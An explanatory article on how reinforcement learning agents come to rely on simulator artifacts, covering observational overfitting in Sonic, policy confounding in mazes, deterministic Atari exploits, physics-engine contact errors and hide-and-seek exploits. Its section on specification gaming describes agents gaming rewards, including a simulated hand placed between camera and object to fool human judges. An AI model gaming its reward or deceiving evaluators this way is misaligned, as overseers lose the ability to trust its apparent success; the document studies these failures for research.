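# How Reinforcement Learning Agents Come to Rely on Simulator Artifacts

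## Simulators, rewards and artifacts

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Many agents that control robots or play games practise in a simulator, which is software that stands in for the place where they will eventually work. No simulator copies a physical place exactly. Features that exist only in the software, such as a light that always falls from the same side or a slightly wrong contact force, are called artifacts. Because the agent earns its reward inside the simulator, its training doesn't distinguish artifacts from features of the real task, and it can finish training with a high score using a method that works only in the simulator.

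### The training loop

When a robot arm is learning to pick up a mug, the state at any moment includes the angle and speed of every joint, the position of the mug and the force of each finger against it. The agent receives only an observation of this state, such as a camera image and joint sensor readings, and responds with an action, such as a set of motor commands. The action changes the state, and the agent then receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The designer writes the rule that produces the reward, which here might be 1 when the mug is ten centimetres above the table and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that it collects more reward.

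What training maximises is a total over time, the return. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the standard form, in which the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return, so a policy that lifts the mug quickly scores higher than one that dawdles. Neither the mug nor the idea of grasping appears in the formula. Training favours whatever behaviour raises the sum.

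Learning of this kind typically takes billions of interactions on hard problems, according to Jeen (2024) in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, and gathering them in the physical world would take an agent hundreds of years. Real robots also break things, including themselves, and somebody has to put the mug back after each attempt. Simulation nearly eliminates these problems. An engineer can stage a slipping grasp 1,000 times, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) observe in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field. The engineer can also restart every attempt from the same saved state and run thousands of copies side by side. The reward rule can directly use facts that a real robot can only estimate, such as the exact position of the mug.

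The target setting is the environment in which the agent is meant to work after training, here a real kitchen. It need not be physical. For an agent that learns to play *Space Invaders*, the target setting is the game itself. Jeen counts such games among the few cases where a simulator can be, for practical purposes, perfect, but a kitchen can't be simulated that accurately.

### Hand-built and learned simulators

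Any simulator has to produce the consequences of an action and also the sensor readings that go with them. In the notation of the *Physical AI* team, slightly simplified:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The dynamics $P_{\text{sim}}$ give the probability of each next state $s_{t+1}$, given the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The observation model $O_{\text{sim}}$ gives the probability of each observation $o_t$ in state $s_t$.

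In a hand-built simulator, people write both parts as code. The state is an explicit list of numbers, including positions, speeds, masses and coefficients of friction. At each step, a physics engine works out which surfaces touch, computes the forces that keep them apart and the friction between them, and moves everything forward by a short time. A renderer then draws the scene as the robot's camera would see it. The simulator uses approximations throughout. MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics research, treats contact as slightly soft, which keeps the calculation smooth and solvable at every step but lets solid bodies overlap a little. Engineers also replace detailed shapes with simple ones in collision tests and approximate friction to reduce computation.

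A learned simulator, which many papers call a world model, is a neural network that predicts what happens next and serves as the training environment. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions match recordings of the real environment or of another simulator, so nobody has to specify the mass of a mug or the rules of friction. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a well-known early example in 2018, which Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour. One network compressed each frame of a video game into a short code, and another predicted the next code from the current one. A run of the policy in an environment is called a rollout. In a learned simulator, each prediction in a rollout becomes the input for the next.

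Learned simulators differ in how much of a conventional simulator they replace. Some keep an explicit state and replace only the physics, for example by predicting how the particles of a fluid or the points of a cloth will move. Video world models replace everything, generating the next frame from earlier frames and an action without keeping a list of objects. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which turns a written prompt into an interactive scene and keeps it consistent for several minutes, has no explicit state or physical parameters that an engineer could inspect. In hybrid systems, a conventional engine computes the motion and a network repaints the image to look more realistic.

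Jeen gives two reasons why learned simulators are at best approximately right. A finite set of recordings cannot cover every situation in a complicated task, so the network must extrapolate to the rest. And even with complete data, a network with a finite number of weights, fitted by a partly random procedure, will only come close. Hand-built simulators are wrong too, but according to *Physical AI* their errors are usually easier to locate. An engineer can often find the wrong friction value, the effect that nobody modelled or the badly chosen solver option in a physics engine, while a learned model spreads its errors across all its weights.

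### Artifacts in observation and in dynamics

An artifact is a feature of the simulator that the target setting lacks. There are two kinds, one for each part of the simulator.

An observation artifact is an artifact in what the agent sees. A simulated depth camera may return a clean distance for every point on the mug, while real depth cameras lose data on shiny surfaces. A policy that uses the depth of a glazed rim to steer the gripper will lack that information in the kitchen. Details that the designer added for convenience or never thought about, such as the running scoreboard in a Sonic video game, can also be observation artifacts.

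A dynamics artifact is a flaw in how the simulator models the effects of the agent's actions. For example, the simulated fingers might sink a millimetre into the wall of the mug and hold it by that overlap, which would be impossible with real ceramic. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents could travel across the floor by "surfing" on top of boxes.

An artifact can also be something the simulator leaves out. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most robot simulators treat a motor as if it delivered the commanded force instantly, and that few model the drop in a battery's voltage under load. Real motors lag, so a policy whose timing depends on an instant response relies on an artifact just as much as one that depends on an impossible grip.

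Roboticists classify the differences between simulation and reality in several ways. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) separates observation mismatch from interaction mismatch. It divides interaction mismatch into errors in the robot's geometry, joint limits and calibration, which accurate modelling can often reduce, and errors in friction, delay and contact, which are harder to remove. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which studies a force-sensitive robot hand, lists a perceptual gap, since simulators often supply an object's exact position, and separate gaps for motors and contact physics, both of which are dynamics in the sense used here. *Physical AI* adds two more problems. Training may not cover the objects and starting positions that the robot will meet, and the simulator's test of success may accept outcomes that would not count as success in reality.

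Aljalbout and colleagues also define the size of the mismatch. For the dynamics it is

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\left[ D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $T_{\text{sim}}$ and $T_{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real dynamics, and $D$ is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A matching formula covers observations. The average runs over states and actions that occur in the real environment, so a simulator can have a small gap and still be badly wrong in states that a real robot seldom reaches. If those states give high reward, a policy in training may spend most of its time in them.

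This reality gap is distinct from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. If the arm lifts the mug in 95 of 100 simulated attempts and in 40 of 100 real ones, its success rates differ by 55 percentage points. The reality gap cannot be closed completely, but an artifact does harm only when the policy comes to depend on it. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that the gap does not have to be closed completely, because a policy can transfer well if it is robust to the differences between simulation and reality.

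### A wrong environment and a wrong reward

Agents also misbehave because the designer wrote the wrong reward, a problem unrelated to simulator artifacts. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes both kinds of failure. In a Lego-stacking task, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another task, a bug in the simulator let a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

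Imagining the same movements in the target setting helps show whether the reward or the simulator is at fault. A real robot that flipped the block would also earn the reward, so the reward was at fault and a flawless simulator would not have helped. A real walking robot that hooked its legs together would presumably go nowhere, so in that case the reward for forward motion was reasonable and the physics was wrong. Dharna and colleagues make the same distinction between imprecise objectives and cases where the objective "may accurately represent the desired outcome" but the environment is defective.

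When researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had people judge from video whether a simulated hand was holding an object, the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The mistake lay in the reward rather than the simulator, because a person watching a real hand from a single fixed angle could be fooled in the same way.

The line between a faulty reward and a faulty simulator is not always clear. Dharna and colleagues also recount experiments with the video game *StarCraft II* in which agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over their units and fought well enough to raise the reward. Dharna and colleagues class this as an environmental weakness because the designers fixed the area's boundary. They note that it would have counted as a fault in the reward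 if the designers had instead added a penalty for leaving the area. Krakovna and colleagues treat the reward and the training environment as two parts of one "task specification", so they would count every example above as specification gaming. That usage suits someone asking whether the designer conveyed the intended task to the agent, but it is too coarse for someone repairing the system, because a better reward does not correct false physics.

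Model exploitation, the narrower term for the subject here, is behaviour that scores well in a simulator because the simulator is wrong. The term excludes agents that merely perform worse because of a simulator's errors, such as an arm that overshoots because the real mug is heavier than the simulated one. That error gave the policy no advantage during training.

### Origins of the problem

The worry is older than modern reinforcement learning. In the early 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics evolved robot controllers instead of designing them. They started from a random population, scored each controller on a task, and let the better ones reproduce with small mutations. The score served the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning. Thousands of trials on a real robot took too long, so simulation was the obvious shortcut. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of "a near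 certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested this warning in *Noise and the reality gap*, and the problem is still usually called the reality gap. They evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulations with no random noise, with the amount measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount, and then ran the controllers on the robot. The realistic level gave the closest match between simulation and reality. At the other two levels, evolution found behaviours that scored highly in simulation but, in their words, "necessarily fail to work in reality". One controller evolved without noise circled its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time, which no physical robot can do. Evolution could also exploit excess noise, and another controller could not move forward without it.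 The evidence was modest, with five runs for each condition and a match that the researchers scored by eye. They concluded that careful simulation can work for simple robots, but doubted that the approach would extend to more complicated ones.

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks as policies, has since taken simulation well past that point. Simulated training has produced four-legged robots that cross rough ground and racing drones that beat human champions. But the old difficulty remains. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may perform superbly in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies", and that moving it to a real machine can then endanger the robot and people nearby.

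Several questions remain. How does a feature irrelevant to the task become correlated with reward and then influence the agent's behaviour? Why does optimisation systematically find a simulator's errors, rather than encountering them only occasionally? Once the artifact is gone, does the agent fail outright or competently pursue a goal nobody intended? Learned simulators raise a more contested question, because some researchers expect their artifacts to be subtler than those of hand-built simulators and less stable from one moment to the next. Finally, how can engineers find artifacts before deployment, and keep a policy from relying on the ones they miss?

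## How an irrelevant feature comes to steer an agent

Because training doesn't separate artifacts from features of the task, a policy can come to depend on anything in its observations that correlates with reward, whether that is an approaching enemy or a number in the corner of the screen. Any such feature is a reward-predictive cue. An accidental cue can track reward because of how the simulator draws its scenes or because of the agent's own habits.

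### The timer and the clouds in Sonic

*Sonic the Hedgehog* is a video game in which the player runs through each level from left to right. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 of its levels. They rewarded each increase in Sonic's horizontal position and continued training until the policy earned a reward of 5,000. They then tested the agents on 11 levels not used in training.

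Saliency maps mark the regions of an image that most affect a network's output. For these policies, the maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. Two further experiments tested the scoreboard directly. In one, the agent saw only the scoreboard, without the ground, enemies or Sonic, and still trained to a reward of 5,000. In the other, a black rectangle covered the scoreboard during training, and the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a network called NatureCNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another called IMPALA.

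Those gains, of about 8% and 11%, are two to three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40. They are small compared with the gap to 5,000, although the test runs began from several starting positions and the two scales may not match exactly. Covering one cue left the clouds and textures in view, and the new levels were probably harder for other reasons. The scoreboard-only experiment shows that the scoreboard held enough information to get through the training levels, but not that an agent that saw the full image used nothing else.

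A timer can guide an agent through a level because the game is deterministic, meaning the same button presses from the same start always have the same result. If the agent runs a level the same way each time, Sonic is always at the edge of the same gap after fourteen seconds, and a policy that jumps then earns reward. On an unfamiliar level, there may be a wall at that moment, or no obstacle.

The background tracks Sonic's progress because the camera follows him. The scenery slides left as he runs right, so within one level a cloud's position on the screen gives a fair estimate of how far he has come. An agent can use that position to predict the reward, which depends on horizontal distance, and the next obstacle, which in a fixed level is always the same distance from the start. The cue can fail in another level, where the same clouds may appear above a different obstacle.

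This result is old. Song and colleagues note that most networks in this kind of reinforcement learning had fewer than a million parameters at the time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to today's much larger policies. Their explanation of the effect is more general.

### Why one level leaves many good policies

Song and colleagues describe the observation as a combination of two parts:

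$$o = h\big(f(s),\; g_\theta(s)\big)$$

The function $f$ maps the underlying state $s$ to features that look the same in every level, such as the player's character, monsters and items. The function $g_\theta$ maps the same state to features that depend on the level $\theta$, such as a background or a texture, and $h$ combines the two into one observation. The physics and the reward are identical in all levels.

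Both parts are functions of the state, so both carry information about it. If $g_\theta$ were pure noise, no policy could benefit from it. Because it encodes the state in a way specific to each level, a policy can read the state from $f$, $g_\theta$ or both and perform equally well in training. A policy that reads only $f$ earns the same return on every level, but one that also reads $g_\theta$ may do much worse on a new level. The generalization gap is the difference between the average return on the training levels and the average return over all possible levels. Song and colleagues call the underlying reliance on $g_\theta$ observational overfitting. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) describes it as a case in which many policies fit the observed data but few capture how the environment works.

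A small example shows why training tends to settle on one of the bad policies. Suppose that the correct action is simply a number equal to $s$, such as a push proportional to how far an object has drifted. The agent observes the true feature, $s$, and an artifact that happens to equal $3s$. Its policy multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

$$a = w_1 \cdot s + w_2 \cdot 3s$$

The action is correct whenever $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$. Infinitely many weights satisfy this, including $(1, 0)$, which ignores the artifact, and $(0, \tfrac{1}{3})$, which ignores the true feature. They all earn the same return, so the reward does not favor any of them.

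The training procedure determines which correct pair of weights the agent learns. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the size of the input that the weight multiplies. If both weights start at zero, $w_2$ grows three times as fast as $w_1$ at every step, because its input is three times as large. The weights keep that ratio until the action is correct, at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. This pair has the smallest sum of squares of all the correct pairs, because gradient descent from zero always reaches the smallest-norm solution for linear problems of this type.

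The action is now $0.1s + 0.9s$, so 90% of the response comes from the artifact. More generally, an artifact equal to $ks$ accounts for $k^2/(1+k^2)$ of the response, which is half when the artifact is as strong as the true feature and 99% when it is ten times as strong. Because this share depends on relative strength and not on relevance to the task, a large, high-contrast background can outweigh a small enemy.

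What happens after training depends on how the artifact differs in the target setting. Take $s = 10$, where the correct action is 10.

- If the artifact disappears and its input reads zero, the action is 1. The agent pushes in the right direction with a tenth of the necessary force.
- If the artifact reverses and equals $-3s$, the action is $1 - 9 = -8$, a strong push the wrong way.
- If the artifact freezes at 30, the action is still 10, and at $s = -10$ it is 8 when it should be $-10$. The agent does almost the same thing whatever the state.

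A second training level in which the artifact equals $-3s$ would remove the ambiguity. The weights would then also have to satisfy $w_1 - 3w_2 = 1$, and only $(1, 0)$ meets both conditions. In this example, variety in training works because the artifact's relationship to $s$ changes between levels, so no nonzero weight on the artifact fits both.

### How the problem grows with the number of features

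Song and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment on the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control theory problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost to be minimised is quadratic in both. The policy is a matrix that multiplies the observation. The observation contains 100 signal values, produced by a mapping that stays the same in every level, and 1,000 noise values, produced by a mapping drawn at random for each level. Either block alone is enough to recover the whole state.

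On a single level, a policy can be optimal whatever fraction $\alpha$ of its response it draws from the signal, with the rest drawn from the noise, but only $\alpha = 1$ is optimal over all levels. When Song and colleagues increased the number of noise dimensions, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of that number, so four times as much irrelevant input would about double the gap. A camera image may contain thousands of numbers that depend incidentally on the state, and very few that show the contact between a finger and a mug.

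They solved a one-step version of the problem exactly. If training starts from zero and the noise patterns of different levels do not overlap, their solution implies that a policy trained on $m$ levels draws a share $m/(m+1)$ of its response from the signal. With one level the share is half, as in the two-feature example where the artifact is as strong as the signal. It rises to about 91% with ten levels and 99% with 99 levels.

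In the one-step version, unlike the full problem, the gap does not keep growing as the number of noise dimensions rises. Song and colleagues suggest that the more complicated cost surface of the full problem leads gradient descent to worse solutions, but they did not prove it.

Real networks have a separate weakness because they start from small random weights instead of zeros. Gradient descent changes a weight only if its input is nonzero at some point in training. Suppose the two-feature agent has a third input that is always zero in the simulator, and that its weight starts at 0.2. The weight never changes, so if the input is 10 in the target setting, it adds 2 to every action. The feature steers the agent even though it never predicted reward and the policy never learned to use it. For the one-step problem, Song and colleagues prove the general result that gradient descent leaves part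 of the random starting policy unchanged.

A bigger network isn't necessarily more prone to the fault. In the linear problem, adding extra layers narrowed the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can express only what a single matrix can. Song and colleagues also showed convolutional networks only the level-specific part of the observation, so the networks could score well only by memorising each level. NatureCNN, the smallest network, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorise two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA failed even with two. The design of the network made some cues harder to use, regardless of what the reward favoured.

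### Correlations that the agent creates

The Sonic timer predicts Sonic's position only because the agent runs each level in the same way. The timer would be nearly useless to an agent that stopped at random. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) called this effect policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither affects the other, and here the common cause is the agent's own policy.

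Their main example is a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left, where it sees a green or purple signal. It must go to the right-hand end, which has a green goal and a purple goal. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. After the start, it sees only its own location, but it has a memory of its recent observations.

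An agent that wanders needs to remember the signal all the way to the end. Training, however, gradually removes the wandering:

1. The agent explores, and learns that the remembered signal determines which goal pays.
2. The cost of each step pushes it towards short routes. It settles on going up at once after a green signal and along the upper row, and down at once after a purple signal and along the lower row.
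3. From then on, every visit to the upper row follows a green signal. The location alone predicts the right goal, so the memory adds nothing.
4. Training continues on runs that all follow these two routes. No run penalises a policy for dropping the signal after the first move, and the policy stops using it.

Suau and colleagues tracked this change by feeding the policy its true memory, then a copy with the signal switched from green to purple, and measuring how much its action probabilities differed. Before training, the switch made practically no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps it made a large difference in the top right cell, where the agent chooses between the goals. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and vanished by 100,000, while the effect at the starting cell kept growing. The policy had learned to use the necessary information when choosing a goal and then stopped using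 it, with no loss of return in training.

The test added ice to the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower rows. An agent that saw green and slips down is now in a place it had only ever reached after seeing purple, so it continues to the purple goal. Average return fell in the icy maze but stayed high in the original.

The ice is new, but every position it produces was possible in the original maze, and the cells, signals and goals have not changed. The agent relied on the regularity of its own routes, which the icy maze lacked. Suau and colleagues call the missing ability out-of-trajectory generalization, to distinguish it from coping with an environment that differs in its rewards or appearance. They give the example of an office robot that always goes to the printer room for copies and takes a corridor to get coffee. When the corridor is blocked, the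 robot goes through the printer room to get coffee and returns with a photocopy instead.

Their formal definition uses a distinction from the study of cause and effect. Let $\Phi(s_t)$ be the part of the available information that the policy uses. A policy $\pi$ confounds it if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi\big(\Phi(s_t), a_t\big) \neq R^\pi\big(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)), a_t\big)$$

or if the same inequality holds for predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward that follows $\Phi(s_t)$ on the routes the policy actually takes. On the right, $\mathrm{do}$ means that somebody sets $\Phi(s_t)$ to that value by intervention, and all histories compatible with it count, including those that the policy never produces. In the maze, an agent that arrives at the green goal by its usual route always receives +1. An agent that somebody places there may receive +1 or -1, depending on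 the signal.

The Sonic timer fits the same definition. Suau and colleagues also describe an agent that crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding cells that carry a penalty. It can see both its location and the number of steps so far. If it always takes the same route, it can choose every correct action from the step count alone. The step count is useless to an agent that moves unpredictably, so a description of the task would leave it out. An agent with a settled policy can therefore replace relevant information with an irrelevant cue, as well as use less information.

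The experiments also tested agents in two other mazes. In Key2Door, the agent starts at the left of a corridor, collects a key near the start and opens a door at the far end. It can see its location but not whether it has the key. During training it always has the key by the third cell, so it learns to treat being further along as a sign that it has the key. In the test, the agent starts one cell from the end without the key. Diversion shows that the problem doesn't depend on memory. The agent sees both its column and its row, but its best route stays in the top row, so the policy learns to ignore the row. A barrier then forces the agent onto the bottom row, where it needs to know which row it is in.

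### Breaking the agent's habits

The remedies that Suau and colleagues propose all broaden the set of routes in the training data. They compared two common algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO learns only from runs of the current policy, and in all three mazes its return in the altered version rose at first, then declined once the agent had committed to a route. DQN learns from a replay buffer, which stores a mix of runs from many earlier policies. With a buffer of 100,000 experiences, it remained optimal in both the original and the altered mazes long after it had settled. When the buffer held only 10,000 experiences, it filled with recent, uniform runs, and DQN's performance in the altered mazes declined too.

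Random actions also helped in some cases. DQN with the small buffer coped with the icy maze if it continued to take a random action 10% of the time. PPO coped if random actions replaced its own with a probability of 20%. Similar noise worked in Diversion but not in Key2Door, probably because noise only produces situations near the agent's usual route. An agent that starts next to the key will nearly always have picked it up before it reaches the door, even if some of its actions are random.

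These remedies have other limits. Enough noise changes which policy is best. For example, an agent whose steps sometimes go astray should keep further from a cliff edge than one with full control. Random exploration can be dangerous on a physical machine, and replay buffers can't grow indefinitely. Suau and colleagues say they have no complete answer. They built their mazes to illustrate a theory and, apart from pointing to earlier findings such as the Sonic timer, left open how often the effect occurs in realistic tasks.

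More exploration doesn't remove a correlation that is built into the simulator. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driving agent that always meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Neither brightness nor traffic causes the other. The pattern comes from human activity, which the agent doesn't observe, and the agent may fail when a special event fills the roads after dark. Trying other routes doesn't break the link, because every daytime street is busy, so someone has to change the simulator. The same is true of correlations that designers deliberately put into training levels, as in CoinRun, a game used as a test case for goal misgeneralization.

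### Games that always unfold the same way

Older work on Atari games shows how well an agent can play without responding to its observations. Researchers have long compared learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that run in an emulator. For almost every game, the emulator began in the same state and responded identically to the same sequence of actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) examines an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this.

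The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of actions it has tried and the rewards that followed. It replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. Because the game plays out the same way every time, one attempt is enough to find a sequence's exact total reward. The method never learns that similar screens call for similar actions. Even so, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games in a 2015 evaluation by Bellemare and colleagues.

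Machado and colleagues then made one change to the environment, which they call sticky actions. At each step, the environment had a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. The change is mild for an agent that watches the screen, since it can correct itself a moment later, but a memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the game. They ran the Brute and DQN, which bases each action on the screen, for 50 million frames in each of five games, with and without sticky actions. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

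| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Under the original rules, the Brute scores about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it loses more than 60% of its score on every game, while DQN's score barely changes. A researcher could not tell from the deterministic scores alone which of the two agents had learned to play.

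Researchers use these games as stand-ins for harder problems, and Machado and colleagues point out that in most problems of interest an agent can hardly ever reproduce a sequence of situations exactly. For those problems, perfect repeatability is a dynamics artifact. It is not an artifact if the target setting is the emulated game itself.

Some remedies in use at the time left the artifact in place. A common one began each test with a random number of idle steps, which varied the starting state but left everything after it deterministic, and methods like the Brute continued to do well. DQN's steady scores show that it did not depend on exact repetition, but they don't show whether it used accidental features of the screen, because sticky actions do not alter those features.

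### Measuring one visual change at a time

Sonic's test levels differed from its training levels in both layout and appearance, so the experiment could not show how much of the gap came from appearance alone. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a simple side-scrolling platform game in which researchers can change one rendering setting at a time while keeping the physics and reward the same. The agent sees a single image of the screen at each step and moves left, right or up.

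With the physics fixed, a change of rendering can affect the agent in only one way. Let $O_\xi(\cdot \mid s)$ be the images that visual setting $\xi$ produces for state $s$. A policy $\pi$ that acts on images then behaves, in terms of states, as

$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \int \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(do \mid s)$$

This is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over the images that the state can produce. If a new background lowers the return, it does so because the same policy now chooses different actions in the same states.

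Cherepanov and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network with PPO on 34 pairs of settings, each with one look for training and another for testing. They did ten training runs per pair. An agent succeeds if it covers 490 units of distance, nearly the length of a perfect run. The table gives average success rates by type of change.

| What changes in the picture | Success with the training look | Success with the changed look |
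|---|---:|---:|
| Agent's own appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Distracting objects | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Colour of the level's layout | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 0.83 | 0.11 |

These figures show the agents' peak performance, because Cherepanov and colleagues recorded the best value each run reached during training. But they make the failures look more severe than they were, because the average distance fell by only about 12% under the filters, so many agents ran most of the course and stopped short of the threshold. The averages also depend on which pairs the researchers selected after a pilot study, and all come from one stylised game.

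A policy that always presses right and jump, regardless of the picture, succeeds 59% of the time. Its return is very poor, about -5,000 compared with a few hundred below zero for the trained agents, because each jump reduces the reward. But its success rate doesn't depend on the rendering and is higher than the trained agents' average under every type of change except a change to the agent's own appearance. The trained agents had learned to jump only in response to visual cues, which became misleading when the rendering changed.

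The background results are the most relevant to the Sonic findings. Agents trained on a plain black background lost 99% of their success rate when the background became purple, lime or indigo. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 19% on the same three new colours, and agents trained on three photographs lost nothing when tested on a different photograph. Varied training had roughly the effect that the linear examples predict.

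A plain black background never changes, so it can't predict reward, and the failure of agents trained on black isn't a case of reliance on a cue. It resembles the case of the input that always read zero in training, because nothing in the simulator ever corrected the network's response to colour. Agents trained in front of a single scrolling photograph lost only about 10% when the photograph changed. A scrolling background gives some indication of progress, as in Sonic, but these agents evidently made little use of it. A policy may therefore not come to depend on a cue that is available during training, and success rates alone do not explain why the Sonic agents used the scenery and these agents largely did not.

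## Errors in simulated physics that earn reward

An error in the simulated physics changes what an action does, whereas a misleading background can change only which action the agent picks. A body may pass through a wall, speed up without any force acting on it, or propel itself with nothing to push against. If any of these raises the reward, training reinforces the actions that led to it.

### How a physics engine steps time and resolves contact

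Real objects move continuously, whereas a physics engine moves them in jumps. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained a robot arm to fit industrial parts together and ran their engine at 120 steps per simulated second, the highest rate that was practical on their computers. Each step then covers about 8.3 milliseconds. Once the engine has the contact forces, moving the bodies is simple arithmetic. For a time step $h$, a common version updates each velocity and then each position:

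$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,M^{-1} f, \qquad x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_{t+h}$$

where $x$ is position, $v$ is velocity, $M$ is mass and $f$ is the total force from contacts, gravity and motors.

Computing the contact forces is much harder. Between rigid bodies, each contact should satisfy

$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \phi\,\lambda = 0$$

where $\phi$ is the gap between the surfaces and $\lambda$ is the force with which they push each other apart. Either the gap is open and the force is zero, or the gap is closed and the surfaces may push. The contacts also affect one another, since pressing one edge of a peg against the side of a hole shifts the load on all the others. Tang and colleagues estimate that accurate simulation of complicated parts can need 1,000 to 10,000 contacts for each pair of bodies, and training has to run faster than real time. Engines therefore settle for approximate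 solutions, and some of the remaining error appears as overlap between solid bodies. Tang and colleagues call such overlap "unavoidable" in simulations with a lot of contact.

The time step also causes overlap. A body moving at 1 metre per second travels 8.3 millimetres between checks, so it can be just short of a wall at one check and several millimetres inside it at the next. At 6 metres per second it travels 50 millimetres, so it can pass through a thin panel undetected unless the engine also examines the path between checks.

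The engine then has to separate the overlapping bodies, and it may push too hard. Suppose a simple engine treats contact as a spring that pushes back with 100 newtons for every millimetre of overlap. A 1-kilogram block drifts into a wall at 1 metre per second and is 8.3 millimetres deep at the next check. The spring pushes with 833 newtons for a whole step, which changes the block's velocity by 6.9 metres per second, so the block leaves at 5.9 metres per second. Its kinetic energy rises from 0.5 joules to almost 18. With a step a tenth as long, the block would spend several steps in contact and leave at about its arrival speed. If the extra energy keeps feeding into new collisions, the speeds can grow until the numbers become meaningless, a failure called numerical blow-up.

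Engineers often prevent this by adding damping or friction that drains energy from the system. Tang and colleagues point out that people usually choose the amounts for stability, not physical accuracy. The damping then becomes an artifact itself. The team's policies at first stopped noticeably off target on the real arm, and removing the artificial friction and damping from the simulator corrected part of the error.

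Other exploitable errors come from the designer's choices about which forces an agent can exert and where the simulated world ends, not from the solver. An engine processes a force with no physical source as accurately as any other, and an endless flat floor is a valid scene.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers among movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40%. At each step after that, the hiders received +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but received no direct reward for doing so.

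The researchers had hoped for much of what followed. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Several other strategies depended on flaws in the simulation.

**Running away indefinitely.** Early versions of the game had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and back away from the seekers indefinitely, keeping the wall between them. The designers added walls around the play area and changed the reward. In the published version, an agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square receives −10, which cancels ten steps of successful hiding.

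Accounts differ on how often the hiders ran off with a box. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders would always win this way, while Packt Hub's summary of the project says it happened "in rare cases" when there was no penalty. The published experiments show that boundaries affected more than this one trick. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and used one agent per team, the hiders again ran away behind boxes, and the contest produced two stages of strategy instead of six.

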